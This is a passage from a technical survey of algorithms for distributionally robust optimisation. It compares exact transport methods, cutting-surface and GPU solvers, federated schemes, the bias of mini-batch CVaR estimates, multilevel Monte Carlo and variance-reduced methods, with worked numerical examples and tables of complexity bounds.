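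These bounds also apply to ordinary training when its loss has kinks, so it too needs sequential updates. Robust training can need more of them, because CVaR can have a kink where one data point replaces another in the worst fraction α, even if every individual loss is smooth. For a smooth convex average, accelerated gradient methods need on the order of 1/√ε full-batch steps, while the subgradient method for CVaR needs on the order of 1/ε². Ignoring constant factors, that is 10 steps compared with 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

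However, the lower bounds are for algorithms that use only the objective's values and gradients. A robust risk has a known structure, since it is a maximum over weights or movements of data points. An algorithm that uses this structure can need fewer rounds.

### An exact method that splits the adversary's problem

Chen and colleagues built a transport method around the fact that the budget is the only thing connecting the data points in the inner problem. It works as follows:

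1. Fix the decision x and try a value of λ.
2. For each data point separately, find the budget bᵢ that maximises the loss the adversary can obtain from that point, minus λbᵢ.
3. Average the budgets. If the average is above ρ, raise λ, and if it is below, lower it. Repeat step 2 until the range for λ is narrow, then blend the two closest allocations so that the average is exactly ρ.
4. Build the worst-case distribution from these budgets, and move x a short distance in the direction that reduces the expected loss under it.
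5. Return to step 1 with the new x. At the end, output the average of the decisions along the way.

Most of the work is in step 2. The adversary may split a data point's weight among several locations, one for each piece of the loss. Once the locations are fixed, choosing the weights is a linear program with two constraints: the weights must sum to one, and the cost must stay within the budget. With only two constraints, there is always an optimal solution with at most two non-zero weights, so the algorithm checks the pieces in pairs. For each pair, it searches for the best split of the weight and the budget, maximising one concave piece at a time within a limited distance of the data point.

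The running time is linear in N, quadratic in K and proportional to log⁴(1/η), where η here is the tolerance of the searches. The fourth power comes from four nested searches, over λ, the budget, the split of the weight and the split of the budget. If each search took ten tries, one data point would need 10,000 evaluations for every pair of pieces. This is a considerable overhead on a small problem, but the method needs hardly any memory, and different processors can handle different data points. The coordinator needs only one total from each worker to adjust λ.

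The outer loop uses ordinary subgradient steps. Chen and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the optimum after O(1/ε²) updates, the same order as the full-batch method for reweighting sets. An error in the inner problem adds to the final error once and doesn't build up over the updates. So the method runs the work within each update in parallel, but the many updates still run one after another.

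The guarantee requires a loss that is the maximum of K functions, or pieces, each convex in the decision and concave in the data. Neural network losses generally lack this form. The number of pairs of pieces also grows quadratically with K, which rules out the 20-item newsvendor problem with Euclidean distance, where roughly one million pieces would make about 550 billion pairs.

For the experiments, Chen and colleagues generated normally distributed data and random quadratic pieces, set the radius to 0.1 and spread the data points over the threads of a laptop processor. They first tested the inner problem alone, with x fixed. Where MOSEK finished, its results matched the new method's to a relative error of about 10⁻⁵. The new method also solved the two problems from the previous section on which both commercial solvers failed, one with 500 data points in 500 dimensions and the other with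 100 points in 1,000 dimensions.

The tests of the full method, including the updates to x, were much smaller, with 25 to 100 data points and 25 to 100 dimensions. The largest took 160 seconds for 50 updates, or about 3.2 seconds each. At that size, the curvature matrices in the standard reformulation hold only 3 million numbers, and MOSEK could solve the whole problem as a baseline. The experiments therefore show that the inner method works where the standard solvers fail, but they don't show the same for training. They also don't separate the time saved by using several threads from the time saved by avoiding the huge matrices.

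Inspecting the worst-case distribution as well as the decision takes further computation. In the largest problems, averaging over the 40 retained updates gave a distribution on 4,040 points. An exact convex program took another 334 seconds to reduce it to roughly 117 points. A linear approximation took only 0.29 seconds but left a slightly larger optimality gap.

### Fewer and larger steps

By contrast, cutting-surface methods take few outer steps, but each step requires more work. The transport dual has a constraint for every location to which the adversary could move a data point. A cutting-surface method starts with a short list of locations and solves a master problem that includes only their constraints. It then searches around each data point for a location whose constraint the current solution violates, adds any it finds to the list and solves the master problem again. The searches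 can run in parallel because they share only the current x and λ.

Luo and Mehrotra (2017), in *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric*, tested this on robust logistic regression. They typically needed 20 to 50 rounds to reach five-digit precision, while the 1/ε² bound for subgradient steps would allow up to 10 billion steps at ε = 10⁻⁵. However, the master problem grows by up to N constraints each round, and it has to be solved before the next searches can start.

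The number of rounds also depends on how the master problem uses the adversary's earlier answers. Tian and Zeng (2026), in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose adding every location in the worst-case distribution at once, then letting the master problem reweight all the locations found so far. They illustrate the benefit with a quantity a that can be 0, 1 or 2 and has a mean of at most 3/2. The decision x must keep the expected value of a²x at or below 1 under every such distribution. The true worst case puts weight 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 2, so x can be at most 1/3.

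Suppose earlier rounds found two distributions, one with equal weights on 0 and 1, and one with weight 2/3 on 1 and 1/3 on 2. A master problem that keeps these weights fixed allows x up to 1/2. If it can change the weights within each distribution, it allows x up to 2/5. Pooling all three locations gives the correct limit of 1/3 with no further rounds.

Tian and Zeng prove that their method stops after finitely many rounds when the decisions and the generated locations stay within bounded sets and the loss is continuous. The guarantee again requires an inner solver that finds the worst distribution to within a known error, which may be difficult when the loss is not concave in the data. If a problem has several robust constraints, each has its own inner problem, and these can be solved in parallel.

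For reweighting sets, *Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Discrete Scenario Support* (Zhang, Ahmed and Lan, 2019) compares methods by the number of rounds and by what can run in parallel within each round. It considers two-stage decisions, where a planner makes a choice, observes one of N scenarios and then responds by solving a linear program. The adversary chooses the scenarios' probabilities. The last column of the table gives the values of the paper's formulas for N = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

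| Method | Order of rounds | Main work in each round | Rounds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benders decomposition (cutting planes) | 1/ε^d | N separate linear programs | 100^d |
| Bundle-level method, mirror descent | 1/ε² | N separate linear programs | 10,000 |
| Primal-dual method with joint constraints | 1/ε | One quadratic program for all scenarios | 100 |
| Primal-dual method with a copy of x per scenario | N/ε | N separate quadratic programs | 1,000,000 |
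| Zhang and colleagues, Euclidean version | √N/ε | N separate quadratic programs | 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, entropy version | √(log N)/ε | N separate quadratic programs | About 300 |

The joint primal-dual method needs the fewest rounds, but its quadratic program couples all the scenarios. Giving each scenario its own copy of x removes the coupling and makes each round parallel, but may require 10,000 times as many rounds to make the copies agree. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this increase by handling the adversary's weights separately from the responses to the scenarios. For a given x, the workers compute all the responses in parallel, and then the algorithm updates the weights.

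The entropy version needs fewer rounds because it measures distance between sets of weights in a way that suits probabilities. The ambiguity set must be simple enough for this measure. For a Wasserstein ball on a fixed list of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues offer a weight update that takes less computation, but the number of rounds returns to √N/ε.

All these formulas are upper bounds, and some are very pessimistic. The cutting-plane bound of 100^d is impractically large even with ten decision variables, but the related method of Luo and Mehrotra finished in a few dozen rounds. A trial run is a better guide to how a cutting-plane method will perform than its worst-case bound.

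### When the data sit on different machines

The workers described so far could be parts of one computer. Hospitals or banks that can't pool their records have to train over a network, where every round takes much longer.

Li and colleagues assume that synchronising processors within one machine takes about 0.01 milliseconds. Over 10,000 rounds, these delays add up to a tenth of a second. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between sites, the total is more than eight minutes. If each update also needs ten extra rounds to find λ or η, the total rises to about an hour and a half, even though each message in those extra rounds is a single number.

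Sending the model itself can take even longer. A million parameters at 8 bytes each make 8 MB per round, or 80 GB over 10,000 rounds, which would take nearly two hours to send in one direction at 100 megabits per second. Ordinary training would send almost as much over the same number of rounds, so robust training adds to this time mainly when it takes more rounds.

A common way to use fewer rounds is to let each site do more work between messages. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gives each site its own copy of the decision. Each site solves its local problem with a penalty for differences between its copy and the others, and then the sites exchange copies. The method adjusts the penalties and repeats these steps until the copies agree.

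*FDR-SVM* (2024) applies this idea to a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. In every round, each client solves a local problem and sends its best model to a server, which combines the models and sends the result back. With three or more clients, this procedure is not guaranteed to converge in general. A second version is, but it adds a strongly convex term to every client's objective, so it does not minimise the original objective exactly.

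The ambiguity set in *FDR-SVM* is also a mixture of Wasserstein balls instead of one ball around the pooled data. This suits clients whose data come from different sources. But the adversary has a separate budget for each client and can't move unused budget between them, so the robust risk may be lower than with a single shared budget of the same total size. A user who wanted protection over a single ball would again face the problem of the two workers.

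Cherukuri, Zolanvari and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization over a network via distributed semi-infinite programming*, use a single Wasserstein ball around all the samples, which are spread over a network of agents. They combine ADMM with the cutting-surface method and prove that the agents approach a solution of the original problem to any accuracy chosen in advance. The agents can therefore keep their data local without changing the ambiguity set. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the number of rounds.

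### What GPU solvers change

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out thousands of simple operations at once. Until recently this was of little use for large optimisation problems, because solvers relied on matrix factorisation, which is hard to divide into simple operations. Newer solvers for linear programs avoid factorisation. They keep one guess for the variables and another for the multipliers. In each iteration, they multiply the constraint matrix by one vector and its transpose by another, then adjust both guesses. This takes many more iterations than an interior-point method, but each iteration takes little computation and is easy to run in parallel.

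Li and colleagues divided the matrix into a grid of blocks and gave each block to one of up to eight GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own block, and the GPUs sum their partial results twice per iteration. On a network-flow problem with 254 million non-zero coefficients, the time fell from 2,943 seconds on one GPU to 504 on eight. On a different type of problem, with 690 million non-zero coefficients, it fell from 377 seconds to 61.

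Smaller problems gained little from additional GPUs because communication between the GPUs took more time than they saved. In the benchmark group with fewer than a million non-zero coefficients, the average time was 5.82 seconds on one GPU, 5.77 on two and 6.79 on eight. In the group with one to ten million, it was 7.21 seconds on one GPU and 7.11 on eight.

A robust problem can easily fall into this middle group. The earlier example with affine pieces and data in a box had 1.5 million variables and would have roughly five to ten million non-zero coefficients as a linear program. If it behaves like the benchmarks, a single GPU would be enough.

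Solvers running on one GPU already compare well with commercial software on linear programs. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), HPR-LP and cuPDLPx each solved 44 of 49 difficult benchmark problems, and HPR-LP solved more than Gurobi did. Such comparisons depend on the error tolerance, which Li and colleagues set to 10⁻⁴ for the standard benchmarks and 10⁻⁶ for most of the huge ones.

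Linear programs cover only some robust problems, such as those with affine pieces and a distance that sums the changes in each coordinate. Euclidean distance and quadratic pieces generally lead to conic programs, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method for Large-Scale Conic Programs* (2025) extends the factorisation-free approach to conic programs, including portfolio problems with many second-order cones.

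Interior-point methods now also run on GPUs, so factorisations are hard but not impossible to split. *CuClarabel* (2024) describes one such solver for conic programs, and notes that MOSEK and Gurobi already spread their linear algebra over several CPU threads. For large problems solved to medium precision, *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports an average speed-up of more than ten times. At high precision the gain was smaller and the GPU solver failed more often, because it rearranges the equations into a form more sensitive to rounding errors. The CPU solvers were also run with some features that normally make them faster switched off.

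GPU solvers can avoid lower precision, at least on smaller quadratic programs. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) reports results for a 500-asset portfolio problem, where its GPU solver and Gurobi agree to all eight decimal places shown and MOSEK differs in the last two.

Memory may be a tighter limit than precision. The workstation in the *CuClarabel* tests had 256 GB of main memory, but its GPU had only 24 GB. A reformulation that repeats every curvature matrix for every data point will fill the GPU's memory before it fills main memory. To solve such a problem on a GPU, the user would have to write it in a form that stores each matrix once, or use a method like that of Chen and colleagues, which never builds the large program.

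## Training on small batches when the adversary reweights the data

Full-batch training computes all N losses before every update. Ordinary training avoids this by using a small random batch, whose average gradient equals the full-data gradient in expectation. Robust training can use random batches too, but its batch gradient is biased because the adversary can only reweight the points in the batch.

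### The mini-batch method

For a reweighting set, each update has four steps:

1. Draw n data points at random and compute their losses and gradients.
2. Find the worst-case weights for these n losses, as if the batch were the whole data set. For CVaR at level α, no weight may exceed 1/(αn).
3. Average the n gradients using those weights.
4. Move x a short distance in the opposite direction.

With α = 10% and n = 50, the method averages the gradients of the five worst points and ignores the other 45. If αn is not a whole number, one more point gets a partial weight. If αn is 1 or less, the worst point gets all the weight.

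*PERO* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted internet traffic, describes this as a common way to train on CVaR at large scale. Levy and colleagues point out that Kawaguchi and Lu had proposed essentially the same method, keeping only the k highest losses in each batch, but did not relate it to CVaR.

### Why the batch objective is too low

The method minimises the robust risk of a batch, averaged over all the batches it might draw, as a surrogate for the true robust risk. This average is never above the true robust risk and is usually below it.

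If a loss equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at level 10% is 1, because the worst tenth of the losses are all 1. In a batch of 10, the adversary can put all its weight on one point, so the batch's CVaR is 1 if any loss in the batch is 1, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate is the average of this value over random batches, which equals the probability that a batch contains at least one loss of 1, or 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

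Suppose a tenth of the losses in a large dataset are 1 and the rest are 0, and the adversary must spread its weight over at least a tenth of the points. The CVaR of the full dataset is then 1. In a batch of 100, the adversary must use at least ten points, so a batch with seven losses of 1 has a CVaR of 0.7, but a batch with thirteen still has a CVaR of only 1. Batches with fewer than ten losses of 1 therefore lower the average, and batches with more than ten don't offset them. The surrogate, which is the expected CVaR of a batch, is about 0.88 for batches of 100 and about 0.96 for batches of 1,000.

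The dual form shows why this happens with every reweighting set. For CVaR with a fixed threshold η, the dual value of a random batch equals, on average, the dual value of the full data. But the inner problem is minimized over η separately for each batch, which can only lower that average or leave it unchanged.

More updates do not remove this error. *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026) proves this for a related method, in which a network of agents trains on finite-sample estimates of CVaR. The agents converge to a minimiser of the surrogate objective, but the bound on the remaining gap in true CVaR depends on the estimation error and the smoothing, not on the number of updates.

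A surrogate that is too low leads training to the wrong decision only if it changes the order of the decisions, which cannot happen when it is too low by the same amount for all of them. Suppose decision A has the loss above and decision B always has a loss of 0.8. B is better, because its CVaR is 0.8 and A's is 1. Training on batches of 10 selects A, because A's surrogate value is only 0.65. With batches of 100, A's surrogate value rises to 0.88, and training selects B.

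If the surrogate is never above the robust risk and at most δ below it at every x, then minimising the surrogate selects a decision whose robust risk is at most δ higher than the best decision's. The selected decision's robust risk is at most its surrogate value plus δ. Its surrogate value is no higher than the best decision's surrogate value, which is no higher than the best decision's robust risk. For batches of 10 in the example, δ is at least 0.35, and choosing A gives a robust risk 0.2 higher than the best decision's.

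### How fast the bias shrinks

Levy and colleagues bound δ for losses between 0 and B. Besides CVaR and the chi-square ball, they study a chi-square penalty, under which the adversary may choose any weights but pays λ times their chi-square divergence from equal weights. Ignoring constants, the bounds are

- CVaR at level α: B/√(αn)
- chi-square ball of radius ρ: B√((1 + ρ) log n / n)
- chi-square penalty λ: B²/(λn)

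For the 0-or-1 loss, the CVaR formula gives errors of 1, 0.32 and 0.1 for batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, while the true errors are 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04. The formula's values are about three times too high, but they shrink at the right rate, by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in batch size. Levy and colleagues prove that losses with only two values make all three bounds tight, up to constants or logarithms. For the ball, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) adapts their argument to policy learning and removes the logarithm.

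Small batches estimate CVaR much more accurately when losses vary smoothly. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, CVaR at level 10% is 0.95, and batches of 10 give 0.909 on average. Batches of 100 give 0.9455, so the error falls from about 0.04 to 0.0045. Levy and colleagues show that the bias shrinks like 1/n for all these sets when the ranked losses have no jumps. The 0-or-1 loss jumps exactly where the worst tenth begins, which is where a jump causes the most bias.

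KL sets can need far larger batches. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) proves that the robust risk of a large enough sample is close to the true one for a family of sets that includes KL balls. But the batch size has to grow exponentially with the radius, because a KL ball of radius ρ lets the adversary put all its weight on any event with a probability of at least e^(−ρ). At ρ = 10, that is about 1 in 22,000. If the loss is 1 in an event with that probability and 0 otherwise, the robust risk is 1, but only about 4% of batches of 1,000 contain the event, so the surrogate is about 0.04.

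Even for CVaR, keeping the bias below ε = 0.01 at α = 10% requires a worst-case batch size of around 1/(αε²) = 100,000 points. The method also needs on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 updates, for a total of about a billion gradient evaluations. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024) observe in *DRAGO* that the method becomes full-batch training if the required batch is larger than the data set.

Large batches also reduce gradient noise. Levy and colleagues prove that the variance of the CVaR batch gradient is at most of order 1/(αn). Lower variance permits larger steps, and with Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, the number of updates can fall from order 1/ε² to 1/ε. Acceleration needs a smooth objective, so they add a small KL penalty of strength τ, which lowers CVaR by at most τ log(1/α). If the losses also vary smoothly enough, the total number of gradient evaluations falls to order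 1/(αε²).

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Levy and colleagues reach the same total without those conditions by using a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, adapted from one by Blanchet and Glynn. It has the same average as the gradient of a very large batch, but most of the time it draws only a few points:

1. Choose a small base size n₀ and a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a maximum.
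2. Draw 2^J × n₀ points and compute the robust gradient of the first n₀.
3. Compute the robust gradient of the whole draw, and subtract the average of the robust gradients of its two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of the chosen level, and add it to the gradient from step 2.

The difference in step 3 measures how much the answer changes when the batch size doubles. The same steps work for the value of the objective, where they are easier to follow. In the 0-or-1 example, the surrogate is 0.65 for batches of 10, 0.74 for batches of 20 and 0.81 for batches of 40. With n₀ = 10 and two levels, the estimator draws 20 points half the time and 40 points the other half. The corrections from draws of 20 contribute 0.09 to the estimator's average, and those from draws of 40 contribute 0.07. Added to the 0.65 for batches of 10, they give 0.81, the value for batches of 40, although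 the average draw has only 30 points.

The saving grows with the number of levels. With ten levels, the estimator matches batches of 10,240 while drawing an average of 110 points. This adds noise, because one estimate in 512 uses all 10,240 points and multiplies the resulting correction by 512.

For CVaR and the chi-square penalty, Levy and colleagues prove that this noise stays small enough for the method to need on the order of 1/(αε²) and 1/(λε²) gradient evaluations, respectively, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no method that learns about the data only through random draws can do better in the worst case. For CVaR, this lower bound holds even when x is a single number. At α = 1%, about one draw in 100 comes from the worst 1% of the losses, and the method needs on the order of 1/ε² such draws.

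The chi-square ball is harder because the variance of its batch gradient can stay at order ρ however large the batch is. Levy and colleagues construct cases where this happens, and the multilevel estimator has a similar problem, so they use the chi-square penalty instead. By duality, the robust risk over the ball is the minimum, over the penalty weight λ, of the penalised risk plus λρ. They therefore minimise over x and λ together.

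Small values of λ make the gradients noisy, and a single run over the whole useful range of λ takes order 1/ε⁵ evaluations, more than the 1/ε⁴ for plain mini-batches. Levy and colleagues split the range into intervals that each span a factor of two, train separately on each, and keep the decision with the lowest estimated value. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this means about eight runs. Together the runs take order ρ/ε³ evaluations, while the best lower bound they cite is ρ/ε². They suggest that users with no particular ρ in mind tune λ directly, which avoids the difficulty.

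### Carrying the threshold or the weights along

The bias comes from solving a new inner problem for every batch. The stochastic dual method avoids this by minimising the dual form over x and η together. For CVaR, it draws one data point at a time. If the loss is above η, the method takes a gradient descent step on x, scaled by 1/α, and raises η. Otherwise, it leaves x unchanged and lowers η. At α = 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall, so η settles where about 1% of the losses exceed it.

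This method has no batch bias, since a wrong η can only overstate CVaR. But at α = 1%, only about one draw in 100 changes x, and that draw's gradient is multiplied by 100. Levy and colleagues derive a bound of order 1/(α²ε²), which is 1/α times their multilevel bound. For the chi-square ball, the dual objective also divides by a multiplier that may approach zero. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that the method failed to converge in practice.

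With a KL set, even the dual gives biased estimates on small batches, because it takes the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a batch average is too low on average. *Learning Distributionally Robust Models at Scale via Composite Optimization* treats several robust problems as compositions of this kind, with one function applied to the average of others. Methods for such problems typically keep a running estimate of the inner average across many batches, so the estimate can improve without large batches.

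Stochastic primal-dual methods track the adversary's weights, one for each of the N data points, instead of a threshold. They move x to reduce the weighted loss and raise the weights of points with high losses. Levy and colleagues estimate that the worst-case total computation for CVaR is roughly N/ε², the same as for full-batch training. A method by Namkoong and Duchi for the chi-square ball needs (1 + ρN)/ε², where ρ is the ball's radius. This is far less computation than full-batch training when ρ is about 1/N, a radius suited to sampling error, but there is no saving at the larger radii suited to distribution shift.

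The table gives these bounds without constant or logarithmic factors. The last column evaluates the CVaR formulas at N = 1,000,000, α = 1% and ε = 0.01.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-square penalty | Chi-square ball | CVaR example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch subgradient | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² | 10 billion |
| Stochastic primal-dual | N/ε² | No bound given | (1 + ρN)/ε² | 10 billion |
| Mini-batch, no smoothness assumed | min(N, 1/(αε²))/ε² | min(N, 1/(λε))/ε² | min(N, (1 + ρ)/ε²)/ε² | 10 billion |
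| Stochastic dual | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(λ²ε²) | No bound given | 100 million |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | ρ/ε³ | 1 million |
| Lower bound for random draws | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | ρ/ε² | 1 million |

These figures are a poor guide for choosing a method. The multilevel bound for CVaR, for instance, includes a squared logarithm that equals about 190 in this example, which cancels its advantage over the dual method.

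### The simple estimator wins in practice

Levy and colleagues tested the methods on two image tasks. One mixed the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set with 600 typed digits, so that typed digits formed a small subgroup. The other used ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. For both, they trained only a linear classifier on features from an existing neural network, which keeps the problem convex.

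To get within 2% of the best training objective, full-batch training needed 27 to 36 times as many gradient evaluations on ImageNet as training on batches of 50 to 5,000 points, and 9 to 16 times as many on the digits. The next table gives the results for the chi-square penalty. One pass is N gradient evaluations.

| Batch size | ImageNet passes | ImageNet minutes | Digits passes | Digits minutes |
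|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 50 | 5 | 116 | 107 | 24 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 | 104 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 | 131 | 4.4 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Full batch | 180 | 380 | 1,680 | 37 |
| Multilevel, n₀ = 10 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Training with fewer gradient evaluations can take longer. On ImageNet, batches of 10 needed 26 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-batch training but took more than twice as long, because tiny batches use the processors inefficiently and add overhead to every update. Increasing the batch size from 50 to 5,000 hardly changed the number of passes over the data and cut training time by a factor of seven. Batches larger than 5,000 wasted gradient evaluations because the noise was already low enough.

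The multilevel estimator has the best bound but never reached the target, which Levy and colleagues attribute to its extra variance. Plain mini-batches did far better than their worst-case bound. Their bias was small for nearly all batch sizes above 10, except with the chi-square ball on the digits.

Levy and colleagues found that the gap between the surrogate and the robust risk was about as large as the theory predicts, but that the two objectives had more similar minimisers than expected. The surrogate underestimated the robust risk without changing the order of the decisions very much. This is not guaranteed for other data, as decisions A and B show.

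Compared with ordinary training, the robust objective reduced the loss of the worst subgroup on the digits by 17.5% to 27%, with no significant harm to the average. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy in the ten worst classes by about four percentage points, but average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%.

### Growing batches

A user who doesn't trust a fixed batch size can start with a small batch and increase the size during training. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2021), in *On Solving Distributionally Robust Optimization Formulations Efficiently*, begin with a single point and make each batch 0.1% larger than the last, until the next batch would include all the data. They sample without replacement and enlarge the radius slightly for small batches.

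Early updates take little computation and bring x into the right region, where the bias matters less. Later updates remove the bias. The batch size reaches 100 after about 4,600 updates and 100,000 gradient evaluations. Growing it to a million points would take only about 9,200 more updates, but would bring the total to a billion evaluations, half of them in the last 700 updates. When to stop is therefore the important choice, and Ghosh and colleagues stop when recent improvement falls below 1%.

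For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, halving the error ε provably takes roughly twice the computation, whereas a method whose computation grows as 1/ε² would need four times as much. The proof covers the stage before the batch reaches N points and assumes the radius is small enough for every data point to keep some weight.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the methods on eight classification data sets with a KL or chi-square uncertainty set. Training with growing batches finished first on seven. On the text collection rcv1, it took 543 seconds, compared with 1,271 for multilevel Monte Carlo and 2,628 for full-batch training. The multilevel method was slower than full-batch training on five of the eight data sets, which agrees with Levy and colleagues' findings. On rcv1, small fixed batches gave clearly higher test errors than growing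 ones, but the difference disappeared as the fixed size approached 100.

The same study reports that ordinary training took nearly 702,000 seconds on rcv1, more than eight days. That figure includes ten-fold cross-validation to choose a regularisation parameter, whereas the robust methods set their radius with a formula and needed no cross-validation. The comparison therefore shows how long tuning takes, and someone who tuned the radius in the same way would lose most of the time saved.

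### Remembering old losses

The lower bound of 1/(αε²) applies to methods that treat every draw as new. But a training set is finite, so a method that revisits the same points can store information about them.

Prospect, an algorithm by Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, keeps a table with the most recent loss, gradient and weight for each data point. Each update works as follows:

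1. Pick a random data point and compute its gradient at the current x.
2. Multiply the gradient by N times the point's weight. Subtract the stored version of the same quantity, and add the stored weighted gradient over all the data.
3. Move x in the opposite direction.
4. Replace one stored loss with its current value, and recompute the worst-case weights from all N stored losses.

The table of losses removes the bias because the adversary now uses all N losses. Some are slightly out of date, but they approach the true losses as x converges. The subtraction in step 2 also removes the noise as x converges, because the new and stored gradients become nearly equal and cancel.

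The result is a different kind of convergence, in which the number of updates grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². For CVaR with a divergence penalty of sufficient strength λ, Prospect needs on the order of

(N + κ/α) log(1/ε)

updates, where the condition number κ compares the steepest and gentlest curvature of the regularised loss. With N = 1,000,000, κ = 10,000 and α = 1%, that is about 9 million updates at ε = 0.01 and 28 million at ε = 10⁻⁶. A 1/(αε²) method would need 10¹⁴ evaluations for the second. On benchmarks with tables, images and text, Prospect converged two to three times faster than standard stochastic methods, a useful gain but much smaller than the formulas suggest.

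Gradient evaluations are also only part of Prospect's work, since step 4 goes through N weights after every update. DRAGO, the later algorithm by Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, uses batches of about N/d points, so that computing the gradients and updating the weights take similar amounts of time. It needs on the order of

[ N/n + L/(αμ) + (N/n)√(NG²/(μλ)) ] log(1/ε)

updates for CVaR, where G is the steepest slope of the loss, L is its largest curvature and μ is the strength of a squared penalty on x. Unlike the fast bound for Prospect, this one holds for any positive λ. It also covers any convex reweighting set whose worst-case weights are easy to compute.

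Both algorithms are fast because of the penalty λ, which changes the objective. To keep a KL penalty from lowering CVaR by more than ε, λ must be around ε/log(1/α), and the last term in the DRAGO bound then grows like 1/√ε. The logarithmic rate therefore applies only to the penalised problem, and CVaR itself takes more computation. For divergence balls with no penalty, Mehta and colleagues cite a method by Carmon and Hausler that needs on the order of N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations. With a million points and ε = 0.01, that is about 22 million evaluations, compared with 10 billion for full-batch training, although each step requires solving a harder subproblem.

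Memory is the other limit. A table of gradients for a million points and 1,000 parameters takes 8 GB. For a linear model, each gradient is a number times the data point, so storing one number per point is enough. For a large neural network, storing a gradient for each data point is infeasible.

### When the loss is not convex

Most of these results also assume convexity, which fails for neural networks. Levy and colleagues note that their bias bounds still hold, since the bounds concern a fixed x. But no practical method is guaranteed to find the global minimum of the surrogate or of the robust risk. The usual goal is near-stationarity, meaning an x at which the gradient of the objective has length at most ε.

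This guarantee is much weaker. A near-stationary x can be a saddle point or a poor local minimum, and because ε now measures a slope, it does not limit how far the robust risk at x is above its minimum. The robust risk at x is still a valid bound, as it is for any decision.

In *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that a stochastic dual method can find a near-stationary point of the penalised robust risk in order 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, the best possible order for ordinary training on smooth non-convex losses. The robust objective can be rough even when the loss is smooth. The chi-square dual squares the part of the loss above the threshold, so a loss that grows like x² becomes an objective that grows like x⁴, with slopes and noise that grow without limit. Jin and colleagues solve this by giving every step the same length and averaging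 gradients over time (momentum). For a smoothed version of CVaR, plain stochastic gradient steps reach the same 1/ε⁴ order, while an earlier method needed 1/ε⁶.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a method that doesn't need the momentum in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A variance-reduced method in the same paper lowers the total number of evaluations to 1/ε³, ignoring constant factors. At ε = 0.1, this is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

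A fixed radius is far harder to handle than a penalty. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the number of evaluations for a family of divergence balls. For chi-square, the bound is 1/ε¹¹, or 100 billion evaluations at ε = 0.1. The dual again divides by a multiplier that may approach zero. The method keeps the multiplier above a small λ₀, which changes the objective by at most 2λ₀ρ, but the objective's curvature can then grow like 1/λ₀³. The work per update doesn't depend on N, and the method outperformed existing ones in the paper's experiments, so the large exponent is due more to the limits of the proof than to how the method behaves.

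Other recent work extends these guarantees to training as practitioners do it. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) analyses a method with momentum and adaptive step sizes. Its error terms include gradient noise, which shrinks with the batch size, and the distance between the current weights and the worst-case weights. *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) alternates between updating the threshold and updating the model, and its bound includes the gradient errors of both updates. A gap remains between convex and non-convex guarantees. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the same stochastic method needs 1/ε² evaluations to get within ε of the minimum when the loss is convex, and 1/ε⁴ to reach near-stationarity of a smoothed objective when the loss is only weakly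 convex.

### Choosing the batch size

For CVaR, the batch size n can be chosen using αn, the expected number of points in a batch that come from the worst fraction α. For a 0-or-1 loss like the one above, the bias is roughly 35% of the range of the losses when αn = 1, 12% when αn = 10 and 4% when αn = 100. An αn of about 10 is a reasonable start, which means a batch of 100 points at α = 10% and 1,000 at α = 1%. Smoothly varying losses need fewer points, and a KL set with a large radius may need so many that a dual method is the better choice.

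A batch of n points is certainly too small for the stated objective if αn is below 1. With 64 points per batch, α = 1% and α = 0.1% produce the same updates, because both put all the weight on the worst point in the batch. If changing α has no effect on training, the first thing to check is whether αn is below 1.

Memory often limits the batch size for large models, but a method can compute losses on a larger batch than it uses for gradients. At α = 1%, it can compute 10,000 losses in small portions, store only the loss values, and then compute gradients for the 100 points with the highest losses.

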